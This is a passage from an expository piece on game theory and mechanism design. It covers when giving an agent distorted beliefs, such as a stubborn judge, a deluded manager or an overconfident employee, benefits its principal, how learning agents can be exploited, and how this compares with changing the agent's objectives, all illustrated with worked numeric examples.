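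|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.50 | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| 1/2 | 0.70 | 42.9% | 87.1% |
| 1/3 | 0.90 | 33.3% | 96.7% |
| 2/7 | 1.00 | 30.0% | 100% |
| 1/4 | Impossible | 0% | 70.0% |

The judge's accuracy rises with her stubbornness until no evidence can convince her, and then it falls back to 70%. Whoever appoints her should therefore choose someone a little less stubborn than that limit, in case they have misjudged how stubborn she is.

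All of this depends on the prosecutor knowing how the judge updates. If he thinks she is Bayesian, he designs his investigation to produce a posterior of 0.5. She moves only to about 0.37, so she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. If the evidence comes from somebody who isn't trying to influence her, she does worse than a Bayesian. With a test that is right 80% of the time, a Bayesian judge reaches the correct verdict 80% of the time. The stubborn judge moves only to 0.41 after an incriminating result, so she acquits whatever the test shows and is still right 70% of the time.

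De Clippel and Zhang extend the theory of persuasion to any rule under which the receiver's posterior is a fixed function of the Bayesian one. They find that which of any two such rules is better for the sender depends on the problem, provided both rules meet a technical condition, as Bayes' rule does. In one of their examples, a customer with a bias against a product does better on average because the seller has to give her better information. But a bias can also be undesirable for the receiver, as with a patient they mention who is slow to accept bad news from a well-meaning doctor.

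In their main analysis, de Clippel and Zhang assume that the sender knows the receiver's updating rule. They extend their method to a sender who knows only the probabilities of several possible rules. They also extend it to a sender who knows only that the receiver's posterior will be close to the Bayesian one, and who therefore guards against the worst case. *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (2022) also studies a sender who assumes only that the receiver behaves roughly like a Bayesian, in problems where the sender and receiver both have quadratic utilities.

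*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) finds that revealing evidence in two steps instead of one helps the sender if the receiver gives her prior too little weight, and hurts him if she gives it too much. One reason is that some of these updating rules change the receiver's belief even when a report contains no information. Suppose a judge replaces her prior odds of guilt with their square root each time she hears a report. Her probability of guilt then goes from 0.30 to 0.40 after one empty report and to 0.45 after two. If she squares the odds instead, it falls to 0.16 and then to 0.03.

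### False beliefs as a commitment

The stubborn judge gains because her beliefs commit her to a high standard of proof. A false belief can commit a firm in a similar way. Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Production costs nothing. If each firm responds optimally to the other, both produce 4 and earn 16. Now suppose the first firm's manager is convinced, whatever the evidence, that the rival will produce nothing. He produces 6, the best choice for a firm with no rival. The rival knows this and produces 3. The price is then 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the rival earns 9.

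If the rival doesn't know about the delusion and produces 4, the price is 2 and the manager's firm earns only 12. If both firms have deluded managers, each produces 6, the price falls to zero and neither firm earns anything. The same problem arises when two agents both commit to driving straight at each other.

Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, ask which distortions can last when both players have them. Each player has a rule that turns the opponent's actual strategy into a believed one, and then responds optimally to that belief. In equilibrium, neither player could gain by having a different rule. Heller and Winter stress that this requires the players to be committed to their beliefs and to respond to each other's biases. They mainly interpret the biases as spreading through social learning, but they also offer an interpretation based on delegation, which is closer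 to the designer's problem.

Every game has an equilibrium of this kind in which one player holds a fixed belief and the other has correct beliefs, as in the example of the two firms. In many common games, players in equilibrium are wishful thinkers who expect the opponent to act more favourably than it will. For instance, if firms compete on price, a manager who expects the rival to charge a lot will charge more himself, which leads the rival to raise its price, so both firms can gain. In some less common games, equilibrium requires pessimism instead.

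But biased beliefs change nothing if either player has an action that is best whatever the other does. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player who cares only about its own payoff defects whatever it believes about the other player's move.

False beliefs can also commit a leader to a plan that others rely on. Espitia lists a 2013 paper on leadership by Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp among several in which overconfidence can serve as a commitment device. As a separate illustration, suppose a chief executive announces a new product and her staff decide whether to train for it. Training would add 3 to profits whichever product the company sells, but the staff will train only if the company is at least 60% likely to keep the new one. Half the time, later evidence will favour switching products, which would add 1 to profits.

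A Bayesian executive switches whenever the evidence favours it, so the staff don't train and she adds 0.5 to profits on average. An executive who is too sure of her first judgement never switches, so the staff train and profits rise by 3. If a switch were worth 8 when the evidence favoured it, the Bayesian would add 4 on average and the company would do better with her.

### Learning from someone who can exploit it

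An agent that meets the same principal many times may use a learning rule instead of reasoning about her plans. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, show that the rule determines whether the principal can exploit the agent. The designer here is whoever builds the agent. Lin and Chen compare what the principal earns with *U*\*, the most she could get by announcing a strategy and having the agent respond optimally.

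An agent has no regret if its long-run average payoff is at least as high as it would have been under any fixed rule that assigns one action to each signal. It has no swap regret if it also couldn't have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Suppose there are no signals, the principal chooses up or down, and the agent chooses A, B or C.

| Agent's action | Agent's payoff if up | Agent's payoff if down | Principal's payoff if up | Principal's payoff if down |
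|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

If the principal announces a fixed mixture of up and down, she can't earn more than 0. The agent chooses C only if she plays up at least half the time, and C then gives her an average of 0 or less.

But suppose the agent always takes the action that would have earned the most so far. The principal plays up for 500 rounds and then down for 500. The agent chooses A until about round 550, when A's total falls below C's. It then chooses C until the end, because B's losses in the first 500 rounds keep its total below C's. The principal earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game. The agent earns 0 in total and has no regret, because no single action would have earned more. But it would have earned 450 more by choosing B every time it chose C.

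Lin and Chen prove that a principal who plays *T* rounds against an agent with total swap regret *S* can't average more than *U*\* plus a term proportional to *S*/*T*, even if she knows the agent's algorithm. The principal can sometimes do much better than *U*\* if the agent has low regret but high swap regret. This bound doesn't hold if the agent has private information, as bidders do in an auction.

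In this game, the agent that loses makes nearly the same choices as a Bayesian who wrongly believes that the principal moves up with a fixed but unknown probability, and who estimates that probability from past rounds. A designer who can't describe how the principal will adapt is therefore safer with a no-swap-regret rule than with Bayes' rule and this model.

However, such a rule only caps the principal's payoff at *U*\*. In the courtroom, *U*\* is the 60% conviction rate the prosecutor gets from a Bayesian judge, so a judge who learns this way does not get the stubborn judge's advantage.

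### Why not change the objective instead?

A designer who writes the agent's objective often doesn't need to give it false beliefs. For the reluctant agent, the designer can remove the extra cost. For the judge, the designer can use a Bayesian who treats a wrongful conviction as nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. That judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9. Against an informed prosecutor, she reaches the same verdicts as the stubborn judge, but she still knows how likely each defendant is to be guilty. This matters if she uses the same beliefs for other decisions, such as whether to grant bail.

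Changing an agent's objectives can also change behaviour that changing its beliefs can't. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player defects whatever it believes about the other player's move, but a player who cares enough about the other's payoff cooperates. Ilinov and colleagues find that, in their setting, the principal can do as well with an agent whose preferences differ from hers in the right way as with one whose beliefs differ in the right way.

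Distorted beliefs are more useful when the principal can't choose the objective. An employer has to take people's preferences largely as they are, and paying them to act differently costs money. Espitia has an example with two equally likely states, in which the employer wants actions of 0 and 10 and the employee wants 3 and about 6.3. The employee's signal is right 80% of the time. The employer's expected losses, including any pay, are:

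| Employee | No bonus | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated | 20.11 | 18.06 |
| Certain that every signal is right | 17.89 | 16.94 |

Her loss would be 25 if she decided without the employee's information. Overconfidence alone is slightly better for her than a bonus alone, and the two together are better still. Espitia shows that, in general, beliefs adjust how strongly the employee responds to information, while pay reduces his average bias. The same beliefs are best with or without bonuses, as long as the average conflict is not too large.

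Ilinov and colleagues point out that a principal can hardly pay for learning if nobody can prove how much the agent learned. In their model, paying for good outcomes is no better than choosing the right beliefs for the agent. But if the principal can set the length of the research herself, she gains much more from that than from choosing the agent's beliefs. In the example from Fernandez and colleagues, if the agent's only alternative is to earn nothing, a well-calibrated agent would accept a period long enough to be right about 82% of the time. The overconfident agent would accept a slightly longer one and be right 84% of the time. When the agents chose the length themselves, neither was right more than 64% of the time.

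When the principal wants to influence others, the agent's contract or objective also has to be visible to them and hard to change. A prosecutor who expects a judge's superiors to relax the judge's standard of proof will prepare weaker evidence. An agent's sincere belief may be more convincing than an instruction if the principal can't easily alter the belief, but if the agent is software, the principal may be able to change either.

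Experience can also correct false beliefs. In the first example, the agent that gives its signal a weight of 0.75 expects signals with a variance of 4/3, but their actual variance is 2, so it could discover its mistake by recording its signals. Espitia's employees are right about how often each signal occurs, so they could discover their mistake only by comparing their signals with what turned out to be true.
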